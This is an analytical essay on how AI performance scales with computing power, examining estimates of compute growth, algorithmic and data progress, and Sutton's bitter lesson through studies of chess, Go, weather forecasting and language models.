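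The oil result concerns BP's exploratory offshore wells. Oil companies use computers to model how seismic waves travel through rock, which helps them judge where to drill. Thompson and colleagues had meant to cover four companies, but two had too few data points. They also didn't trust the data for Chevron, whose success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next. For BP, they first removed a time trend, because the easier sites had already gone. They estimate that its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing power. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have added 228 points. Because these two effects are very large and mostly cancel, a modest error in either would change the result a lot.

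### Game trees and weather grids

In chess, each improvement takes much more computing power because a program looks ahead by considering each possible move, each reply to it, and so on. If each player had 10 possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. Every further move multiplies the work by 10, so the depth a program can reach grows with the logarithm of its computing power. In practice, each extra move of depth also adds about the same number of Elo points, though the branching doesn't explain why, so the program's rating grows roughly with the logarithm of its computing power too.

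Programmers can get more from extra compute by making a program ignore unpromising moves. If it had to consider only 4 moves at each turn instead of 10, ten times the compute would let it look about 1.7 moves further ahead instead of 1. Go is harder than chess because each turn allows many more moves. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Thompson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov.

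A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how they affect each other. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes makes eight times as many, which takes about eight times the computation. The leading European forecasting centre used boxes 210 km wide in 1979 and 9 km wide in 2016. Forecasters would like to reach 1 km, with more vertical levels and variables, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. They also run each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small differences can grow into large ones, and this can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100.

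If eight times the compute halves the box size, resolution improves with the cube root of compute. That is a power law, so the grid alone doesn't produce logarithmic returns. Ten times the compute makes the boxes about 2.2 times finer but reduces the three-day forecast error by only about 8%. The returns must therefore be weak mostly because a finer grid and the other uses of compute improve the forecast only a little.

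Thompson and colleagues' data can't really establish that the returns are logarithmic, which they present as a departure from the power laws that economists usually assume. When they fitted power laws to the same data, the fits were about as good, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. In Go, the power law explained 63% of the variation, compared with 49% for the logarithmic curve. The exponents for chess and Go are both 0.05, the same as Kaplan's for language models, but this is a coincidence because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent but not the result of any game.

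### How much of the progress came from compute

Compute for chess grew 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase added 242 Elo points, so this growth would add about 34 points a year, and chess programs gained 37.6. By this estimate, compute accounts for 90% of the progress, and better software for less than 4 points a year.

I would be wrong to take that split literally, though, if software was improving steadily over the same decades.

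Suppose ten times the compute adds 100 points by itself, and better software adds 20 points every year. In the roughly seven years that compute takes to grow tenfold, software would add about 143 points, so a line fitted to performance against compute would have a slope of about 243 points per tenfold increase. That is nearly the slope Thompson and colleagues found, yet software supplies more than half of the progress in this example.

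Other evidence on the effect of compute alone is mixed. When the Deep Blue team planned the hardware to beat Kasparov, they estimated that ten times the speed was worth 200 points. At that rate, compute would still account for 28 of the 37.6 points a year. But Thompson and colleagues also compared changes from one observation to the next, which removes the shared upward trend. The chess slope then fell to 93 points, or 13 points a year, and compute explained only 3% of the variation. They note that this test is harsh because programmers may need time to exploit faster machines. It also uses different data, with 82 observations instead of the main analysis's 31. The slope for Go stayed much closer to its value in the main analysis, at 209 points, while the figure for oil halved.

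They also cite an experiment that suggests software's role was not small. A modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. If the desktop was, say, a thousand times slower than Deep Blue, the fitted slope implies it should have been about 730 points weaker, and better software made up the difference. Software improving at less than 4 points a year would have needed nearly 200 years to do that. Old programs also play much better on modern machines, so faster hardware clearly mattered too.

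The headline result, that compute explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, measures how closely the observations follow the fitted line, not compute's share of the progress. In Go, compute explains 49% of the variation. But it grew by 0.29 tenfold increases a year, at 246 Elo points each, which comes to 71 points a year, or 85% of the 84 points that Go programs gained. This comparison is rough because the 84 is an average since the 1970s, while the compute figures start in 1990. Individual Go programs varied widely in how well they used their hardware, which lowers the 49% without affecting the 85%.

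Thompson and colleagues give conflicting figures for the growth in computing power used by Go programs. They write that it grew about a hundred billion-fold from 1990, which they describe as doubling every year, but near the end of the paper they put the total at 390 million-fold. The smaller total fits their regression's estimate of 95% a year, which comes to about 500 million-fold over thirty years. A hundred billion-fold increase would require growth of about 130% a year, and compute would then account for 90 Elo points a year, more than Go programs gained. For chess, they give a hundred million-fold increase in one place and a 140-fold increase in another, and only the larger figure fits growth of 38% a year since 1957.

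Go also shows why the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree by sampling possible games, and it made Go programs much stronger. Two years later MoGo's creators adopted the method and moved to supercomputers at the same time.

To isolate the effect of compute, researchers have to keep the method fixed, and the paper has one such test, in an appendix. The team behind Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that runs on volunteers' computers, applied increasing amounts of compute to the same method. By the coefficients in the regression table, ten times the compute added about 0.3 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins. (The text gives this gain as 3%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) In the main analysis, which covers the same type of protein, the gain was 6.7 points. Rosetta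 may simply make poor use of extra compute, but much of the 6.7 points probably came from better methods, such as AlphaFold's, that arrived along with more compute.

Thompson and colleagues cite experiments in each field as evidence that computing power caused the improvement. Weather forecasters, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but not how much of the historical improvement it caused. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than the percentages alone suggest, because it credits half or more of the improvement to computing power and, implicitly, to the algorithm changes needed to harness it.

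### How fast AI training compute is growing

Compute for chess took about seven years to grow tenfold, while training compute for the leading language models has been growing tenfold about every 17 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, estimates that this training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the original Chinchilla formula implies that compute alone cuts the reducible loss by about 22% a year and halves it in a little under three years.

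The growth in training compute has come from faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth and longer runs for about a third. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the leading developers will reach this limit around 2027.

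A faster chip may also cost more, so it isn't necessarily a cheaper way to compute. For Sutton's argument, the relevant split is between cheaper hardware and higher spending. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Together these give 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the measured fivefold growth, although the two rates cover slightly different periods. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending for the rest.

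The 49% annual gain is an average over a few uneven years, and Epoch AI gives it a confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the gain over a longer period also averages around 49% a year, with Nvidia's GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016.

These figures use purchase prices and theoretical peak speeds, and developers' costs can follow a different trend. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, and hourly rental prices for chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

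It is less certain that training runs have kept growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer reports that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, so factors other than compute evidently mattered too.

Total computing power at the leading companies has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But these totals also cover experiments and serving customers, and a company can multiply its compute without putting much more of it into pre-training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure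 of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published pre-training losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, before falling quickly in 2026.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

Computer chess after Deep Blue fits Sutton's view that researchers only have to wait for computation to get cheaper. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of the hardware used for top-level chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while the programs kept improving. They estimate that chess hardware became about 48% more cost-effective each year. Chess compute grew by an average of 38% a year, so all of that growth could have happened without higher spending.

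Better chips alone couldn't have offset the weak returns for language models. If budgets had stayed flat while chips improved by 49% a year, growth in compute would have cut the reducible loss by about 6% a year instead of 22%, and halving it would have taken about 11 years.

Higher spending also makes Sutton's lesson apply much sooner. Suppose built-in expertise gives a system a lead that a general method would need ten times the compute to match, and that the system gains nothing from more compute. The general method would catch up in about 17 months at the recent growth rate, but would take nearly six years if compute grew only because chips got cheaper.

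On the other hand, spending grows only as long as someone thinks the next model will be worth the money, and it can't grow several-fold a year indefinitely. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI estimates, or almost 1% of the world's output. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of new chips. Sutton's argument for the long run needs only the cheaper hardware, but most of the recent pace has depended on the budgets. (A later section works out what slower growth would mean for forecasts.)

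### Lu's case for efficiency doublings

Lu argues that AI scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. He distinguishes *logical compute*, the work that a model's design implies, from the physical resources needed to do it. In his notation, power multiplied by time equals logical compute divided by efficiency. Efficiency depends on the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the model's architecture and the software that keeps the chips busy. A scaling law gives the logical compute needed to reach a given loss, and efficiency determines how much power and time that takes.

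He then lets efficiency double r times a year while the yearly supply of physical resources stays constant. Compute accumulates over t years, and the fraction of the initial reducible loss that remains is

(1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2))^(−k),

where k is the exponent for compute. With the original Chinchilla value of k, 0.155, ten years without any efficiency gains would remove 31% of the reducible loss. If efficiency doubled every two years, roughly as under Moore's law, ten years would remove 50%, and if it doubled every 16 months they would remove 60%.

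Lu's own chart shows slower progress because he sets k at 0.063. That is close to Kaplan's exponent, but Kaplan's exponent describes total loss and assumes no floor, while Lu's formula describes only the loss above the floor. With k at 0.063, ten years of doubling every two years would remove only 25% of the reducible loss.

Lu's main claim holds in the long run, since power and budgets can't grow without limit, but it doesn't describe the past few years very well. To sustain fivefold yearly growth with constant resources, efficiency would have to double about 2.3 times a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which is only about 0.6 doublings. Lu allows that bigger clusters and power budgets can contribute, and they have contributed most of the growth. However, Epoch AI's chip figure leaves out some of what Lu counts as efficiency, such as the switch to less precise arithmetic,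 because it weights each operation by the number of bits it uses.

Lu gives two examples of efficiency doubling faster. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months. The cost of running a GPT-3.5-level language model fell more than 280-fold in two years, which is about 4 efficiency doublings a year. Newer estimates also show running costs falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate of 13-fold a year.

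But none of these rates belongs in Lu's formula. They measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and that cost falls partly because newer models need fewer operations. Under Lu's definition, needing fewer operations reduces the logical compute required, whereas r should measure only how cheaply developers can carry out a given amount of logical compute. Using the 280-fold figure for r would therefore count better methods as cheaper hardware.

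## Why some methods gain more from compute than others

A better training method can cut the compute needed for a given loss by the same factor at every scale, leaving the returns to compute as weak as before, or it can make the loss fall faster as compute grows. A method that does the second may do worse than its rivals at small scales and still overtake them at larger ones. This is how the bitter lesson could hold even if loss falls as slowly with compute as Ord describes.

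### How a slow method overtakes a slower one

Suppose method A relies on built-in expertise and has a reducible loss of x^(−0.05), where x is compute relative to today's. Method B is more general, and its reducible loss is 1.5·x^(−0.10). B's reducible loss starts 50% higher than A's, but its exponent is twice as large. The table assumes compute grows fourfold a year.

| Compute relative to today | Years from now | Loss of A | Loss of B |
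|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3,325 | 5.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The curves cross where 1.5·x^(−0.10) = x^(−0.05), so x = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. B therefore does worse than A for almost six years before overtaking it. B's returns are still poor, since halving its loss takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the compute. It overtakes A only because halving A's loss would take about a million times the compute.

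On this reading, the bitter lesson is a claim about exponents. Sutton suggests that expertise tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use computation, which might lower its exponent. He allows that expertise and computation needn't conflict in principle. Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, one of Sutton's own examples, combined massive search with expert knowledge of chess.

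Nielsen also questions the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective. In the example, the wait for B to overtake A depends heavily on how far behind B starts. The curves cross at x = h^(1/(b−a)), where h is B's initial loss divided by A's, and a and b are the two exponents. If B started with twice A's loss instead of 1.5 times, the crossing would move from about 3,300 to about a million times today's compute, or from six years away to ten.

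A researcher with a small budget would reject B, because seeing that B improves faster requires training both methods at several scales. Researchers also make the opposite mistake. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### Measuring better methods in units of compute

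Researchers usually measure a new method by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain. In his essay for Forethought, Ord assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year and the gain from better methods grows threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold.

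A *scale-dependent improvement* is a change of method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it offered little at first. It became important as models grew. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network, by contrast helped at every size.

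For two power laws with exponents a (old method) and b (new method), the gain grows as C^(b/a − 1), where C is the compute used with the new method. If the exponents are equal, the gain is constant. In the example above, b/a is 2, so B's gain over A is x/3,325. It is far below 1 today, reaches 1 at the crossing, and is about 300 at a million times today's compute. A figure for B's gain is therefore meaningless without the scale at which it was measured.

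### The estimate of 22,000-fold progress

The best-known measurement assumes there is no such dependence on scale. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard sets of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token of training text becomes steadily more effective every year. On their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

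Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They did not directly observe a gain as large as even 10,000, and they warn that some innovations may do little for small models.

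Their data also make it hard to separate the two causes, since compute and methods improved together. Fits in which the scaling exponents themselves change performed nearly as well as the preferred one. Parker Whitfill has also objected that the fit treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Anson Ho, the lead author, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, because true progress could be up to nine times slower.

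### From LSTMs to Transformers

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the improvements responsible by removing them one at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried this on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models. They replaced individual components with older or simpler alternatives and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

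Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (a simple rule applied inside the network) gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way to encode each token's position gave 1.44-fold, and moving the normalization step gave 1.87-fold. The standard modern optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain over plain gradient descent. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

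These gains didn't multiply, either. Based on the individual tests, reverting four components together should have made the model 3.55 times less efficient, but it made the model only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the original, because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

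They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, which reads text in order and carries a limited memory forward. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding generous estimates from other studies of the gains from better text, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token uses only part of the network) brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

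One explanation is that LSTMs and Transformers have different scaling slopes. Researchers trained both at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9.

| Method | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
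| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. If we extend the fitted curves to lower compute, they cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, so this looks like the crossover example at compute far above the crossing point. The four newer components, by contrast, hardly changed the slope.

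All three exponents are well below the original Chinchilla law's 0.155. Gundlach and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer from Hoffmann's team. Their result for the Transformer is close to what Porian's team found with the same tokenizer.

### What switching to Chinchilla saved

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues study is the switch from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and text to the Chinchilla recipe. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated the loss a developer's model would reach under Kaplan's recipe. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recipes give almost the same loss, which helps explain why nobody noticed the error sooner. Switching reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and their formula implies a factor of about 45 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

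Ho and colleagues had estimated a two- to fourfold saving at the scale of the leading models of their time. Both calculations assume that developers had been following Kaplan closely, but for many models it's unclear what recipe the developer used.

Gundlach and colleagues extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's recipe gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain would be only about 20-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a 32-fold gain over a decade.

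Under their result, the speed of progress depends on which method is used as the reference. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer, but with more compute each year. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold (assuming, as they do, that this gain doesn't depend on scale), so progress relative to the ordinary Transformer is zero. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finds it very confusing to call the growing gain algorithmic progress, since nobody has improved the algorithm.

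It also affects forecasts that multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency, as Ord's twelvefold figure does. Part of the threefold yearly gain may just be the growing advantage of Transformers over methods that nobody uses any more. A forecaster who starts from today's Transformers shouldn't count that part, because the scaling law for Transformers already includes it.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

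The main weakness is that the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times larger than those used in the experiments, so small errors in the exponents can change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the paper. It is 6,930 in the conference abstract, twice the figure in the later version, though the share from scale-dependent changes is close to 90% in both.

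Nobody has a strong reason to train an LSTM with 10²² FLOP, so a direct check is unlikely. A fair one would also be hard, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues concede that similar effort might have found better settings for LSTMs, though the two-layer LSTM they tried was worse at every size. On the other hand, their tests may understate the Transformers' advantage, because they trained on passages of only 128 tokens and Ho and colleagues note that the advantage may be larger with longer text.

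Other evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech-recognition study that also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, but also several studies that found little difference between architectures. Gundlach and colleagues may also have classed too many improvements as independent of scale. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman points to work on mixture-of-experts models in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimate of this gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another is 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

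I would put much more weight on the direction of the result than on the total of 3,360.

### Do better algorithms only lower a constant?

Ord argues that algorithmic progress doesn't improve how AI scales. He writes that if higher quality required exponentially more compute before, it still does after a year of better algorithms, but the constant is about a third as large. Computer scientists wouldn't be very impressed by that kind of progress on an exponential-time problem.

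The experiments mostly support Ord for changes within the Transformer era. When Gundlach and colleagues added the newer components, the exponent rose only from 0.089 to 0.093, so most of the benefit of these components is a constant factor. But the switch from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have changed the exponent. Ord's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about better algorithms, though it may hold for most of the years in which he made his observations.

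His broader complaint also still applies despite the improvement in slope. Measured from the floor, the compute required grows as roughly the 15th power of accuracy for the LSTM and the 11th power for the Transformer, which he would still consider far from tractable. He ends his essay by suggesting that someone may yet discover a learning architecture with much stronger returns to scale, which the human mind shows is possible and for which the Transformer would be a modest precedent.

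### Better data as the rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test changes in training text, which some researchers think matter most. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters tend to label everything except compute as algorithmic progress, which hides the contribution of data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. He attributes almost all of the difference to a larger dataset that more closely resembles the tasks people want models to do.

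Millidge compares the older model to a child who wandered in from the jungle and the newer one to a child whose parents have prepared it obsessively for an exam. The two have the same aptitude, but the prepared child does better. Llama 2 may still know more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that knowledge isn't tested. He also points to spending on expert-written training data, which Scale AI and Surge AI supply. Each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new methods on old and new data to test this explanation.

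Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a representative public training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while updating the recipe gave only 3.7.

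This is good evidence for Millidge's claim at small scale. But the two gains would multiply to about 44-fold, while Patel and Han measured joint progress of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As with Gundlach's components, multiplying separate gains overstates the total. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and patents, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English prose.

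The results also may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because those models have little capacity to waste. They think the main value of newer recipes may be that they make very large training runs possible, by preventing instabilities and memory problems that don't occur in small runs.

### A measured crossover in data filtering

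Selecting text is a form of human expertise, and it too seems to have a crossover. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions, which kept from 2.1% to about half of the text. The researchers started with a pool of 670 million tokens and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text when it ran out.

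At low compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. With enough compute, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing better on it than on most of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

Mohri and colleagues then added extra web documents after shuffling the words in each one. A model with 330 million parameters performed better with most amounts of this shuffled text than without it. Related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear in the same document, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that.

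Unfiltered text takes more training to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text won, but about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion. Extrapolating from such results suggests that an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, a level that would take nearly five years to reach if compute grew fivefold a year.

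The effect is partly due to scarcity, because a strict filter leaves so little text that the model must train on it many times. With unlimited excellent text, filtering might never do worse than not filtering. The projection also extends far beyond the experiments, which used pools of at most 10 billion tokens. Still, it gives a concrete reason to doubt that the 12-fold gain from data in Patel and Han's experiment would hold at the largest scales, since much of that gain came from better filtering.

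### How fast methods are improving

In his 2026 newsletter, Ho accepts that better data and scale-dependent improvements probably matter, but he isn't convinced that either can explain the fastest estimates of efficiency gains. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, once post-training is included. At that rate, training would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he finds it hard to believe that the differences in their algorithms alone could explain this.

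Synthetic data and *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could explain some of the gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with much less additional compute, but it doesn't give the developer of the largest model a comparable gain.

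Byrnes is more sceptical of fast progress in the core algorithms. He thinks they have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He argues that some higher estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because the chips are harder to coordinate, and then writes software that restores it. The software is real technical progress, but the company's growth in compute already includes its effect.

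Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), software optimizations (2.5-fold) and data (8-fold). He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

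The estimates below differ partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training methods and data, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and public text at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
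| Byrnes | Core algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | about 1.3-fold |
| Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 |

Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent improvements can't easily explain that progress, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

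### Compute and "secret sauce"

Another way to separate the effects of compute and methods is to compare developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It estimated how much each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, depended on its compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

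By one estimate, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. Methods mattered more among less capable models. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared across the field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The most efficient developer got up to 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and within one company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others.

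The frontier result depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 and assume that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes the growth in compute nearly 5,000-fold. Epoch AI's estimate is about 19 times lower, which would make the growth only about 260-fold. By Mertens and colleagues' formula, compute would then account for around three-quarters of the improvement instead of more than all of it. They got similar overall results when they left out models whose compute figures came from their least reliable source, so compute probably still mattered most, but its exact share isn't well established.

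They also found no significant change over time in how strongly scores responded to compute. Their data begin well after the Transformer was introduced, so this result fits Gundlach's finding that later improvements mostly shift the curve without making it steeper.

Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* highlights this kind of progress with examples of small models that beat much larger ones. These examples are a good argument against judging a model by its size or compute alone, but they are weaker evidence that scale has stopped helping. The small model usually has newer methods and better data, and may have learned from a larger model's output. To test the returns to scale, we would need to give the large model the same advantages.

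### Do language models follow the bitter lesson?

Sutton disagrees with the many people who see language models as the clearest success of his lesson. According to *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he accepts that language models use massive computation and scale with the available data, but objects that they also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn directly from experience to surpass them eventually, which would make language models method A in the crossover example.

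Patel replied in a later episode that training on human text needn't be a dead end just because the supply is limited. StationLM quotes him comparing the text to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't leave civilization "on a dead end track". He also cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games before playing against itself, and AlphaZero, which started with only the rules. Both became superhuman, so a system that starts from human examples can later exceed them. Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* reports Patel's conclusion that language models might reach human-level general intelligence first, by imitating people and then learning from rewards, and that their successors might follow Sutton's vision.

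Sutton's prediction would be easier to assess if someone had measured how quickly a system that learns only from experience improves with compute on the broad tasks language models perform. Without that measurement, we can't say whether or when such a system would overtake language models.

The evidence on data suggests that language models don't owe their success to compute alone. Millidge compares the billions of dollars spent on expert-written examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to put their knowledge into programs by hand. He takes the need for so much expert effort as a sign that current models lack some core ability to learn, and it has moved him slightly towards longer timelines. Mohri and colleagues found that enough compute may make filtering unnecessary, but filtering only removes text. Expert-written examples can add knowledge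 that isn't on the web, and more compute wouldn't supply that knowledge unless models could discover it themselves.

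## From lower loss to longer tasks

People don't buy language models for their loss, and an improvement that looks tiny on one scale can look substantial on another. Whether the returns to compute are weak therefore depends partly on how they are measured.

### Why benchmark scores flatten

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. As models improve, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A weak model does no better than guessing, which gives 25% on questions with four options. Better models pick up the easy questions and then most of the rest, until only the hardest remain. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function,

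score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The slope of this curve is a × score × (1 − score), which shrinks towards zero at both ends. A gain in capability that lifts a score from 50% to 73% would lift 90% only to 96%, and 99% only to 99.6%. The last gain is just 0.6 points, but it removes more than 60% of the model's remaining errors. All three gains multiply the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. A percentage score has to flatten near 100 because few questions are left to get right, whether or not the model has stopped improving.

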